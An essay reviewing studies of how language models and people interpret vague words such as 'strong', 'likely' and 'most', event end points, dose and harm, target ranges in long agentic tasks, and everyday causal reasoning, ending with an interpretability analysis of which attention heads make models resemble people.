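A listener can use the same formula to learn about someone they have never met. If every strength from 1 to 10 is equally common, the listener's best guess for a new player is 5.5. Hearing that the player is strong raises the guess to 7.3, because high strengths exceed more of the possible thresholds. Hearing "not strong" lowers it to 4.

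### Where people and an early model put the threshold

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, places θ where people do. The prompt described a game of tug-of-war as a short computer program in which players' strengths vary around an average of 50. The model had to translate "Jack is strong" into a line of code stating that Jack's strength exceeds some threshold. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave that line when the threshold was 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Sixty people, split between two experiments, set the same thresholds with a slider.

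The model's thresholds resembled people's for every description of Jack's strength that had no negation, including "very strong", but only half the time for "not weak" and its variants. For descriptions of weakness, using "weak" or "not strong", the only clear match was a control sentence about average strength. The model's thresholds for these descriptions tended to be higher than people's, so some players would count as weak by the model's thresholds but not by people's.

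The model had little trouble with changes of context. In the second experiment, beginners had an average strength of 30, intermediate players 50 and professionals 70. The model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences, even when it had to infer that "someone new to the game" was a beginner.

The model's failures to match people are less certain than its successes. Lipkin and colleagues tested for similarity, and with about 30 answers per sentence, the lack of a significant match doesn't prove that the model and people differ. They also used people's answers to other sentences to set the spread of the model's estimates, which made a match easier.

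Adverbs can move a threshold too, since "very hot" water has to be hotter than "hot" water. *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (Lorge and Pierrehumbert, 2023) studied 24 adverbs of likelihood, frequency and degree in several early models. It placed each adverb on a scale by measuring how adding it changed a model's internal representation of an adjective. The best model, a large version of BERT, put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88 for likelihood words such as "perhaps" but only 0.39 for degree words such as "slightly" and "very".

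Lorge and Pierrehumbert also removed adverbs from Reddit posts and asked the models to fill in the blanks. One post says that slavery was not moral but was "certainly" legal. BERT's first choice was "not", which doesn't make sense after "but". People would be unlikely to choose "not", though they might not guess "certainly" either. In the ranking test, the correct order of the adverbs came from linguistic theory and dictionary definitions, so the test measures whether the models matched that standard, not how closely they agreed with people.

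### Newer models get the order right but not always the level

More recent models are much better at ordering vague words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability words. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and gave almost exactly the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

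Models assigned most of the other words higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so the human average falls between the two readings. The models' estimates seem to match the second group's.

People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. The models place the two words almost equally far from the middle, but people place "unlikely" further from it than "likely". A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may therefore expect a lower risk than the model would assign to the word. Petridis and colleagues also found signs that negative words shifted more than positive ones, which would fit the earlier trouble with "weak". But the difference was only about 2 points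 and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

The differences are larger for quantity words. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) tested five models and 240 people in six languages, using pictures of black squares and white circles. Each model and person chose whether "a few", "some", "many" or "most" of the objects were squares, and also estimated the percentage. The estimate helps distinguish a model that misjudges the picture from one that uses the word differently.

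People most often used "most" when they thought 91–100% of the objects were squares. For o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, two models trained to reason at length before answering, the most common range was somewhere between 51% and 70%. The middle half of people's uses of "many" ran from 40% to 80%, compared with 30% to 50% for these models.

The standard definition of "most" requires only more than half, so the reasoning models could be right to use it for 55% and still differ from people. GPT-4o broke the definition as well, since the middle half of its uses of "most" ran from 40% to 70%. The words on offer probably exaggerate the human preference, because people who saw almost nothing but squares couldn't choose a stronger term such as "nearly all". But the result fits an earlier finding, described in *VAQUUM* (2025), that language models matched people better on precise expressions than on vague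 ones such as "many".

The number a model attaches to a word matters more when the model has to act on it. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, varying the size of the increase with adverbs such as "slightly", "considerably" and "drastically", and recorded the share of their time the model assigned to it. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all typically produced 50%. "Moderately" produced 45%, less than "slightly", while "drastically" produced 70%.

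When the prompt gave the current share, the choice of word mattered a lot if that share was low and hardly at all if it was high. If architects already spent 75% of their time on innovation, all ten words typically led to 80%. Some of this is sensible, because a share that is already large has less room to increase. Tabach did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether people would separate "slightly" from "somewhat" any better. The experiment also had no version without an adverb, so this model may choose 50% whenever someone asks for "more", whatever the adverb.

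Models also seem better at judging which political party emphasizes an issue most than at judging how much a given party emphasizes it. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models about the priorities of eight parties in Japan and South Korea. They checked the answers against researchers' measurements of how much of each party's manifesto covered each issue. When asked which of four parties emphasized an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored at most 22.2%. When asked whether an issue was a core priority for one party, a moderate focus, a minor mention or not really addressed, they were right 22.4% of the time, while always answering "not really addressed" would have scored 37.9%.

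Attia and Chudziak conclude that the models have learned the order of the parties but not their levels, because accuracy rose to 95.6% when the prompt supplied the correct level for each party. But with the levels in the prompt, the models only had to copy the answer. The original question also didn't define a "core priority" as more than 10% of a manifesto. A model that had accurate information that a party devoted 8% of its manifesto to welfare could reasonably have called welfare a core priority and been marked wrong. Supplying the percentages without the levels would show whether the models lacked the facts or applied a different threshold for "core priority".

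"Enough" and "too" differ from "strong" because their thresholds depend on a result. Water is enough if the plant recovers, and a box is too heavy if nobody can lift it. The closest test of these words uses sentences such as "It was so big that it fell over", where the size passed the level that causes the fall. "I was so happy that I was freed" looks similar, but there the freeing causes the happiness. According to *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2024), telling such sentences apart requires knowing which part is the cause, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could not reliably tell them apart. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) re-examined many constructions of this sort and found that models' word predictions often do carry strong signals of the differences. Neither result shows how much water a model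 would label enough, or whether people would agree.

### How people think about dose and harm

People can be wrong about a threshold that exists in the world. Toxicologists' guiding principle is that a chemical's toxicity depends on the dose, and they often look for the highest dose that causes no toxic effect. Open Access Government's *The challenge of determining the health risks of low dose chemical exposures* (2025) describes this dose as a common basis for setting safe levels.

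Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, compared 170 toxicologists with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, and checked the results in larger surveys. The public was much less sensitive to dose than the experts. People tended to see a chemical as either safe or dangerous, and to treat even a small exposure to a dangerous one as almost certain to cause harm. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognized that exposure to a carcinogen doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. The same people paid more attention to dose when the chemical was a prescription drug. Neil and colleagues suggest that people think of carcinogens much as they think of contagion, where a single contact can be enough.

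People make similar judgments about food. *Too good to be true* (Oakes and Slotterback, 2005) gives the example that people typically expect three slices of bacon (109 calories) to cause more weight gain than a large raisin bran muffin (460 calories). *Thinking of food* mentions that many people consider a diet with no salt or sugar healthier than the same diet with a pinch of either, although the body needs some salt.

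These beliefs can change quickly. Saleh, Bearth and Siegrist (2020), in *Addressing Chemophobia*, showed some of 448 Swiss participants a video of less than three minutes on basic toxicology, including dose. That group averaged 5.0 correct answers out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people who had watched a video about black holes. It was also less afraid of chemicals. The study did not measure whether the effect lasted. Still, how well a model agrees with people about dose could depend on what those people had recently watched.

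Fear of small doses is not always a mistake. In a 2017 article described by Food Packaging Forum, Bruce Lanphear argued that some widespread pollutants may have no threshold and may do proportionately more harm at the lowest doses. People with relevant training also disagree about thresholds. Of the 237 laboratory workers in Italy surveyed in *Chemical risk and safety awareness, perception, and practices*, 48.5% agreed that carcinogens that don't damage genes have a threshold dose below which they cause no tumours, 25.3% disagreed, and the rest were uncertain.

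Even when a pollutant has no threshold, a small exposure may be very unlikely to cause harm. A trace might add one chance in ten million of cancer. About 30% of the public in the American research did not agree that such a risk was too small to worry about. They may still have understood the chemistry, since that risk would mean 30 extra cancers in a country of 300 million people. Toxicology can't settle how much risk is worth worrying about, because that is a value judgment.

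These surveys questioned only people, so they don't show how a language model would answer. Giving models the same questionnaire would show whether they resemble the experts or the public, because the two groups' answers are far enough apart to distinguish. A model that answered like the public would probably condemn a farmer for leaving a harmless trace of pesticide on an apple, and many people would agree with that judgment.

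### "Tell me if the error rate gets high"

Suppose the owner of an online shop gives this instruction to an AI agent. Over the next ten days, the share of orders that fail is 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.5%, 3% and 6%. The owner would call anything above 1% high, but hasn't said so.

| Agent's threshold | Alerts sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 7 | Four needless alerts, which may teach the owner to ignore them |
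| 1% | 3 | What the owner wanted |
| 5% | 1 | No warning at 1.5% or 3%, and a first alert only at 6% |

All three agents would rank the ten days identically, so a test of order could not tell them apart.

The right threshold also depends on what the rate is compared with. A 1% failure rate is high for card payments but would be excellent for software that transcribes speech. There may also be an external threshold, such as a rate above which the payment company suspends the shop's account. The agent could look that up, but the owner may want to hear about problems well before the rate gets that high.

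Giving a number avoids most of this. When Tabach asked Claude Haiku for a specific share instead of "slightly more", it set exactly that share. An owner without a number in mind could ask for an alert whenever the rate is double last month's. Or the agent could propose 1% before it starts watching, and the owner could correct it.

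## Bounds: end points, ceilings and target ranges

An agent that reports a high error rate has to know when to start acting, but many tasks also require knowing when to stop. Someone filling a watering can stops at the brim, and someone keeping a fern damp has to avoid soaking it. Many ordinary verbs include bounds like these in their meaning, and so does any goal that can be overshot. Researchers have tested language models on both the verbs and the goals, mostly in separate experiments with different models.

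### Eating an apple and eating apples

"I ate an apple" describes an event that ends when the apple is gone, while "I ate apples" describes one with no set end. Linguists call an event telic, from the Greek word for a goal, if it has a built-in end point, and atelic if it doesn't. The same verb can describe both kinds of event. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (Friedrich, Xue and Palmer, 2022) gives the example that swimming across a lake is telic but swimming in a lake is atelic. With verbs such as "eat", the end point comes from the object. *A dependently-typed calculus of event telicity and culminativity* (2025) therefore treats such an event as telic if and only if the thing it affects is bounded, as one apple is and an unstated number of apples is not.

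The usual test is to add a length of time. "In an hour" gives the time something took to finish, while "for an hour" gives the time it went on. "I ate an apple in an hour" and "I ate apples for an hour" both sound natural, but swapping the time phrases makes both sentences odd.

In September 2026, Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke (2026), in *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition*, turned this test into a measurement, using OpenAI's GPT-2, a model from 2019. They relied on surprisal, which is higher for words that a model gives a lower probability:

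surprisal(word) = −log2 P(word given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Xia and colleagues calculated the average surprisal of each sentence twice, once with "for an hour" at the end and once with "in an hour", and subtracted the second average from the first. If the result was positive, "for an hour" was the less expected ending, and they labelled the sentence telic.

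Three linguists judged whether 200 sentences, spoken by children or by adults to children, were telic (describing an event with a natural end point) or atelic (without one). GPT-2's labels matched theirs 70.5% of the time. Labelling every sentence atelic would have scored 77%, because the linguists judged 154 of them atelic. GPT-2 identified only 21 of the 46 telic sentences. Its agreement rose to 87.5% under more lenient scoring, but the linguists' judgments are an uncertain standard, since all three agreed on only 43.5% of the sentences. Some readers accept "I ate an apple for an hour", for example, because the person may not have finished the apple.

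GPT-2 may also have been using a shortcut. A simple classifier predicted GPT-2's labels for the children's speech perfectly, relying almost entirely on whether a word such as "a" or "the" followed the verb. That cue separates "ate an apple" from "ate apples", but it would wrongly label "pushed a cart" as having an end point.

Ordinary speakers don't follow the textbook closely either. Xia and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by the linguist Angeliek van Hout in which Dutch adults took a bounded object to imply an end point about 78% of the time and English-speaking adults only about 25%.

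### Whether "was building" means "built"

An event can have an end point that nobody reaches. If the neighbour says, "I was repotting your fern when the phone rang," the fern may or may not be in its new pot. But if the neighbour says, "I was running when the phone rang," the neighbour certainly ran. Linguists call this contrast the imperfective paradox.

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, used 400 short examples to test whether models treat an action in progress as completed. For example, a model read that a carpenter was building a gazebo and had to say whether "the carpenter built a gazebo" was true, false or unknown. The correct answer is "unknown". They tested seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with instructions to reason as strict logicians. Six said "true" for 94% to 100% of such examples, and Qwen2.5 did so for 53%. When the text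 added that something had cut the action short, such as a storm destroying the unfinished frame, the models still said the action had been completed in 46% to 75% of cases.

Prompts that made the models more cautious about building also tended to make them too cautious about running. The table shows how often Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered correctly.

| Prompt | "Was building" (correct answer: unknown) | "Was running" (correct answer: true) |
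|---|---|---|
| Reason as a strict logician | 2% | 98% |
| The same task with the linguistic rule explained | 36% | 99% |
| Think step by step | 67% | 65% |
| First imagine three ways the event could be interrupted | 97% | 0% |

With the last prompt, Llama classified every event as not having happened, instead of learning which events have end points. Without special prompts, larger models did better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 treated every unfinished event as finished, but the 32-billion version got 91% of the "was building" examples right and at least 83% of the "was running" ones.

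Ma and Miyao's results measure only correctness, because they did not ask people the same questions. People often make the supposed mistake too. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, asked 108 native English speakers whether sentences such as "I was eating a strawberry" necessarily mean that "I ate a strawberry" is true. In theory, the answer is "no" for all 30 of their telic phrases. People leaned clearly towards "no" for only four: writing a novel, finding a parking spot, reaching a summit and returning home. They leaned towards "yes" for 14, including the strawberry, and were divided on the rest. One participant explained that the answer depended on how likely the person was to finish, and people give up on writing a novel far more often than on eating a strawberry.

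In *World Knowledge Resolves Some Aspectual Ambiguity*, the same researchers, Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2025), then explicitly ruled out completion by adding interruptions, such as a bird stealing the strawberry. They collected about 50 answers for each phrase. Answers shifted towards "no" for nearly all the instantaneous events, such as catching a ball, but for only about half of those that take time. Many people still thought that someone who gave up before the last chapter had read the book, or that someone who turned back with a sprained ankle had walked up the mountain.

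GPT-4's answers to the same questions were much more extreme, and often nearly unanimous where people were split. It answered "yes" to the strawberry question 94% of the time without the bird and never with it. For the book, it never answered "yes" until the text mentioned that the reader had given up, and then it did so 85% of the time. People were divided on both versions of the book question. GPT-4's percentages come from repeated answers by one model, so they aren't equivalent to a survey.

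*How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people more directly, using 16 stories from earlier human studies. In one story, Lena either "ran" or "was running" down the stairs, and the reader judges whether she is downstairs. The table compares seven models' average accuracy with people's.

| Wording in the story | Statement to judge | Expected answer | Models | People |
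|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran | Lena is downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Ran | Lena is not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Was running | Lena is downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Was running | Lena is not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The expected answers for "was running" are debatable. Lena had not arrived while she was still running, but she may have arrived by the end of the story, and a model that chose "can't decide" would have been marked wrong. The models' low accuracy may therefore be a poor measure of their logic. But this ambiguity doesn't explain why people gave the expected answers far more often than the models did.

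The distinction matters for judgments about causes. In another of the stories, Rob is in the kitchen and Alisha is arranging flowers when a sudden loud noise occurs. If Rob "was washing" the dishes, he may have dropped one. If he "washed" them, he had finished, so Alisha more likely caused the noise. De Langis and colleagues report that the models also had trouble with this kind of inference.

### Goals that it is possible to overshoot

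A goal with a target range has a best level, and going above it is as much a failure as falling below it. The simplest formula for this is:

R(x) = −(x − x\*)²

Here x is the current level, x\* is the target and R is the reward. Suppose a fern does best with 10 units of water in its pot. The reward is −4 at 8 units, 0 at 10, −4 at 12 and −100 at 20. Adding two units raises the reward by 4 if the pot holds 8, but lowers it by 4 if the pot already holds 10.

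Diminishing returns are different, because more always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. With a square-root utility for two goods, a and b, the total is:

U(a, b) = √a + √b

Someone who divides 100 units evenly between two goods gets a total value of √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, but putting everything into one good gives only √100 + √0 = 10. A split of 60 and 40 also gives about 14.1, so the division doesn't have to be exactly even. Without diminishing returns, the total would be the sum of the two amounts, 100 however the units were divided, and there would be no reason to balance them.

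*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to both kinds of goal over many decisions. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did each of four tasks 10 times, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, then replied with one or two whole numbers. Each part of the task had its own reward figure, so a good score on one part could not hide a bad score on another.

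| Task | The model decides | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | How many potatoes to harvest from a stock that regrows | Partly failed, by taking too many | Partly failed, by taking too few |
| One target | How much to consume to keep one bodily level near its target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two targets | The same, for two independent levels | Failed | Failed, sometimes extremely |
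| Diminishing returns | How to divide up to 10 units a step between two goals | Failed, but mostly succeeded when given a hint | Failed |

Most of these verdicts come from the project's code page, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*. Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and chose examples of each pattern but did not publish failure rates, so it is unclear how many runs went wrong. Some runs went well to the end, and many of the others went well for dozens of steps before going wrong.

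In the renewable-resource task, the stock changes according to this rule, with a maximum of 20:

next stock = (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1

A model with a full stock can take five potatoes at every step, because (20 − 5 + 1)^1.1 is 21.1 and the stock returns to 20. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up but took two, three and four potatoes in rotation, an average of three. The instructions may have encouraged this caution by warning that no potatoes would regrow after a complete harvest, although under the actual rule one always does.

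The target tasks use a band instead of a single best point. A model earns a point for each unit it consumes and incurs no penalty while the level is within 10 units of the target. Outside that band, it loses 10 points at every step for each unit between the level and the target. It therefore benefits from going slightly over the target, but going past the edge of the band is a mistake.

GPT-4o mini did this in one of the two-target runs. After some overshooting, it began adding 15 units to one level, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325 units, which put the level almost 11,000 above its target of 100. The formula gave that step 325 points for consumption and subtracted more than 100,000 for the excess.

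In the diminishing-returns task, one Claude run started with fairly even splits, moved gradually towards the first goal, and then put all 10 units into it for the last 90 steps. Its harvesting rewards totalled about 254 points, compared with about 337 for an even split. The task also penalised imbalance separately, and the penalty on the last step alone was 460 points.

No people played these games. Pihlakas and Kuriakose cite research suggesting that people generally prefer a moderate amount of several things to an extreme amount of one, but that research doesn't show how people would manage potatoes over 100 rounds. Every task has better and worse answers, so the results show that the models made mistakes, but not whether people would have made the same ones.

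### A wrong belief or a repeated habit

The models probably didn't lack the idea of a bound or assume that more was always better. Both generally kept a single level near its target, which requires adding when it is low and waiting when it is high. Early in one two-target run, GPT-4o mini often added exactly the amount that was missing. In another run, one level was 48 units too high, and the model let it fall to 31 by adding almost nothing for five steps. It then began adding five units a step, and the level finished 131 above the target.

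Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models understood the tasks but later drifted away from them. They suggest self-imitation as one possible reason, meaning that a model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current state. The logs fit this explanation well. After 15, 20, 25 and 30, the obvious next number in a text is 35, regardless of its effect on a bodily level. In a diminishing-returns run, GPT-4o mini also moved one unit at a time from a split of 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10. It could go no further, so it repeated that last split until the run ended.

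Self-imitation can't be the full explanation, because the models could also have imitated themselves in the single-target task, where they rarely failed. Keeping track of two goals must have added some difficulty. Claude failed when its instructions said only that each further unit would earn less, but it mostly succeeded when a hint added that balancing the goals was therefore beneficial. Claude may have known the rule without inferring from it that it should balance the goals.

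Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may teach models to add rewards together, which often makes it acceptable to pursue one goal and ignore the rest. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because a model that simply added up the figures in front of it would have calculated enormous losses and stopped. Another possibility is that long, repetitive tasks gradually disturb a model's internal activity. Models also fail in other kinds of long task. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misread delivery schedules or forgot orders.

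The post adds that models usually don't recover once they have changed course. This is partly due to the design of the target tasks, where a model can raise a level but not lower it, and random changes bring it down by only about one unit a step on average. A model that was 200 units over the target would have finished far too high even if it did nothing for the rest of the run, but it could have stopped raising the level further.

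Further experiments could distinguish whether a language model has the wrong causal model or has the right one but stops acting on it. Each test below starts from a run in which a level is already far too high.

| Test | Result if the model assumes more is always better | Result if it is imitating its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what adding 10 more units would do to the penalty | It predicts no harm | It predicts a larger penalty, then may add the units anyway |
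| Show the same level with no history | It adds more | It adds nothing |
| Replace its history with a sensible player's actions | It adds more | It adds nothing |
| Replace its history with unrelated text of the same length | It adds more | It adds nothing |

The last test would also help separate imitation from the effects of input length. If the model still added units after long unrelated text, but not when it had no history, input length would be a more likely cause than the pattern of past actions. A correct prediction followed by a harmful action would be an example of knowledge that a model has but doesn't use.

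## Whether people and models make the same causal errors

Most of the comparisons so far assumed that people have causal models and asked whether language models share them. Some psychologists doubt that assumption and think people answer most everyday causal questions by matching them to familiar situations, without working through a general model. If so, a language model could resemble people by making the same mistakes, even if neither answers from a consistent theory.

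### World models and pattern matching

In this debate, a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and guides behaviour. Someone with a world model of falling objects works out that a fragile thing is likely to shatter when it hits a hard surface, and does not just associate "glass" with "break". A person who knows that turning 180 degrees from north means facing south should also know that the same turn from south means facing north. And "north of" should work in the same way whether it describes a city or a chair, which psychologists call role-filler independence.

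The rival view is that people respond to the whole situation, including details that are logically irrelevant. This kind of pattern matching can draw on abstract knowledge, so it is more than a habit of putting certain words together. But the view still predicts that replacing a chair with a city will sometimes change the answer.

People often behave this way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* reports that people who solve a logic problem about one topic may fail a logically identical one about another. In one older experiment, people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number, and many who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400. A third possibility is that people have abstract models but lack the time and memory to use them fully. The mutation sampler, which fitted the students' answers in the collider experiments, is a theory of this kind.

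Researchers similarly disagree about language models. Probes can find the state of a board game or the coordinates of a place in a model's internal activity, but *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) notes that models still have trouble tracking changing situations. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that earlier models often relied on misleading shortcuts, but that current models do not rely only on shallow shortcuts.

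Pattern matching can also do more than its name suggests. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sports report published that day with nonsense words. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that the report was about an American football player's statistics and one-year contract, although it got the teams wrong. They conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it. On this view, the disagreement is more about how much models' answers depend on details that shouldn't matter, which researchers can measure, than about whether models understand anything.

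### The same problems for people and models

For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (version dated October 2026), Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan wrote 433 short problems about everyday situations and compared the answers of 142 people with those of 46 language models. Each problem had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

People got 71% right on average, while DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%. Google's gemma-4-12b, which has 12 billion parameters, matched people best but got only 61% right.

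The table leaves out three of the 11 categories, which cover the positions of two objects or two people. The last column is gemma-4-12b's average score for the correct answer minus its average score for the wrong one, so a negative number means the model tended to score the wrong answer higher.

| Type of problem | Example | People correct | Model's preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
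| An action changes an object's state | Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet? | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | Ali tilts one side of a seesaw down. Does the other side go up? | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state alone | Ali fills the sink while an empty glass is on the table. Is the glass wet? | 79% | 2.7 |
| Left, right, front or behind, with a distant place | Ali faces away from Chicago, then turns 180 degrees. Is Chicago in front? | 75% | 4.5 |
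| An action leaves an object's position alone | Ali bumps the lamp while a glass of wine is on the table. Does the wine spill? | 70% | −1.0 |
| Left, right, front or behind, with a nearby object | A painting is to Ali's left, and Ali turns left. Is it in front? | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass directions, with a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it still north? | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, with a nearby object | A box is east of Ali, who turns around. Is it still east? | 58% | −7.3 |

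People and the model found nearly the same categories difficult, with a correlation of 0.89 across all 11 categories and both ways of asking. The match was weaker on individual problems within a category, but simple measures of how common the wording was could not fully explain the match there.

People and models both did worse when an action had no effect. The models that predicted the results of economic studies had a similar weakness, since they rarely chose "no significant effect". Many people and models may therefore share a tendency to expect effects where there are none.

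### The soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan asked about the same situations in two ways. They either gave the cause and asked for the outcome or gave the outcome and asked for the cause, and a world model should support both inferences.

In one problem, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Only 31% of people gave the answer in the answer key, that the soup would get colder. But when the problem said that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, 95% correctly chose the table over the stove. Gemma-3-27b, an earlier Google model, got both versions wrong, so it matched most people only on the first.

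This looks like a contradiction in people's reasoning, but one set of beliefs could produce both answers. Suppose someone assumes that Ali turned on the stove in order to heat the soup and will probably move it there. They might give soup on the table a 0.4 chance of getting colder, and soup already on the stove a 0.02 chance. The more likely outcome for soup on the table is then "warmer". If they learn that the soup got colder, and both places were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

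P(table given colder) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.02) = 0.95

The second version is easier because it states the outcome that the first leaves uncertain.

In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the food or drink, a detail they consider irrelevant. With coffee on the table, 79% of people said that it would get colder, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. People could have used a sensible causal model and assumed different circumstances, since coffee on a table is usually hot and freshly poured, while stew may still need heating. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked for the more likely answer, not a certain one. Specifying in the question that the food or drink is hot and stays on the table would show how much of the difference comes from these assumptions.

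### North of a painting, north of Chicago

Errors on the compass problems are harder to defend in this way. Anything north of Ali is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. Yet people answered correctly only 64% of the time for cities and other distant places, and 58% of the time for nearby objects such as paintings.

Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that "Chicago" brings to mind a map, on which north obviously stays fixed, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people rarely think about compass directions. If this were the reason, questions about left, right, front and behind should be easier with a painting than with a city. Studdiford and Lupyan write in their discussion that people did show this pattern, but their results show the reverse, since people got 67% correct for nearby objects and 75% for distant places. The gap on the compass problems is also small, and the margins of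 error overlap.

On some of these problems, the object hardly mattered. When Milwaukee was east of Ali and Ali turned around, 33% of people correctly said that Milwaukee was still to the east, and 31% did when the object was a painting. Many people may believe that turning around reverses every direction, as it does "in front" and "behind". That would be a mistaken general rule, like the belief that a ball leaving a curved enclosure keeps curving, so mistakes alone can't show that people lack an abstract model. Answers that change with the object, as they did for coffee and stew, are better evidence of pattern matching.

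Averages can also hide differences between individuals. If half the participants always used the right rule and half always used the wrong one, the group would score 50%, even though everyone had a consistent model. Checking whether the same person gives different answers for Milwaukee and a painting would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Carelessness and bad questions

Paid online participants may answer carelessly. Studdiford and Lupyan excluded those who failed attention checks or answered too fast, then tested a second group of 70 people. Later in the session, this group saw problems they had got wrong again and were asked to explain their answers. The odds of a wrong answer were about 3.8 times higher when the participant had got the problem wrong the first time, and some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Random guessing would not produce this consistency,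 although someone who misread an ambiguous problem might well misread it the same way twice.

Some of the problems are also questionable. According to the answer key, a glass on a table breaks if Ali bumps the table, which is far from certain. The key also has a bowling ball still close to Ali after Ali throws it, and only about 10% of people agreed. One entry seems to be an error. A painting is to Ali's left, someone moves it left, and the keyed answer is that it is now to Ali's right. The 70% of people who chose "left" counted as wrong.

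Problems like these make people look worse at causal reasoning than they are. But DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 agreed with the answer key almost nine times out of ten, so most of the key is probably defensible. Errors in the key also can't explain why people and models tended to choose the same supposedly wrong answers, though an ambiguous problem could lead both to the same reasonable interpretation.

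### Which parts of a model make it resemble people

Similar answers can come from different processes, so Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the internal components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. The paper often calls these heads neurons, though an attention head is a larger unit.

They used activation patching to sort the heads:

1. They started with a problem, such as the one in which a painting is north of Ali.
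2. They wrote three versions that changed the correct answer, for instance by replacing "north" with "south", and three that did not, for instance by replacing the painting with a mountain.
3. They patched each version into the original problem, one head at a time, and measured the effect on the model's preference for the correct answer.

A head was structure-sensitive if replacing "north" had the larger effect, and content-sensitive if replacing the painting did. Every model examined had both kinds of head, so the models encoded some of the abstract structure of the problems.

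The researchers then switched off more and more heads by setting their output to zero. In gemma-4-12b, switching off content-sensitive heads left the correlation with people's answers about 0.2 lower, on average, than switching off the same number of structure-sensitive heads. Switching off structure-sensitive heads had about as little effect as switching off random heads. The pattern was similar across 15 models. The activity of content-sensitive heads also better predicted which problems people would find hard, but its advantage over the activity of structure-sensitive heads was small once the researchers accounted for the type of problem and its wording.

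Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they match patterns. They repeated the experiment with the coffee-and-stew problems and others like them, and got the same result.

Switching off content-sensitive heads may have made the models resemble people less simply because it did more damage. Across the 15 models, it also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads did. A model that can no longer distinguish the objects in a problem will do badly at it, and will stop resembling people for that reason alone. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect every later layer, while the random heads came from the whole network. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would show whether the loss of content mattered specifically or the damage was just more severe.

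### From attention heads to people

Even if the result about models is right, it may not apply to people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human errors whatever caused them. If people reason with abstract causal models but run out of time or memory, their writing may contain mistakes that a language model could learn to reproduce by matching patterns. The attention heads would then explain how the language model reproduces those mistakes, but not how people think.

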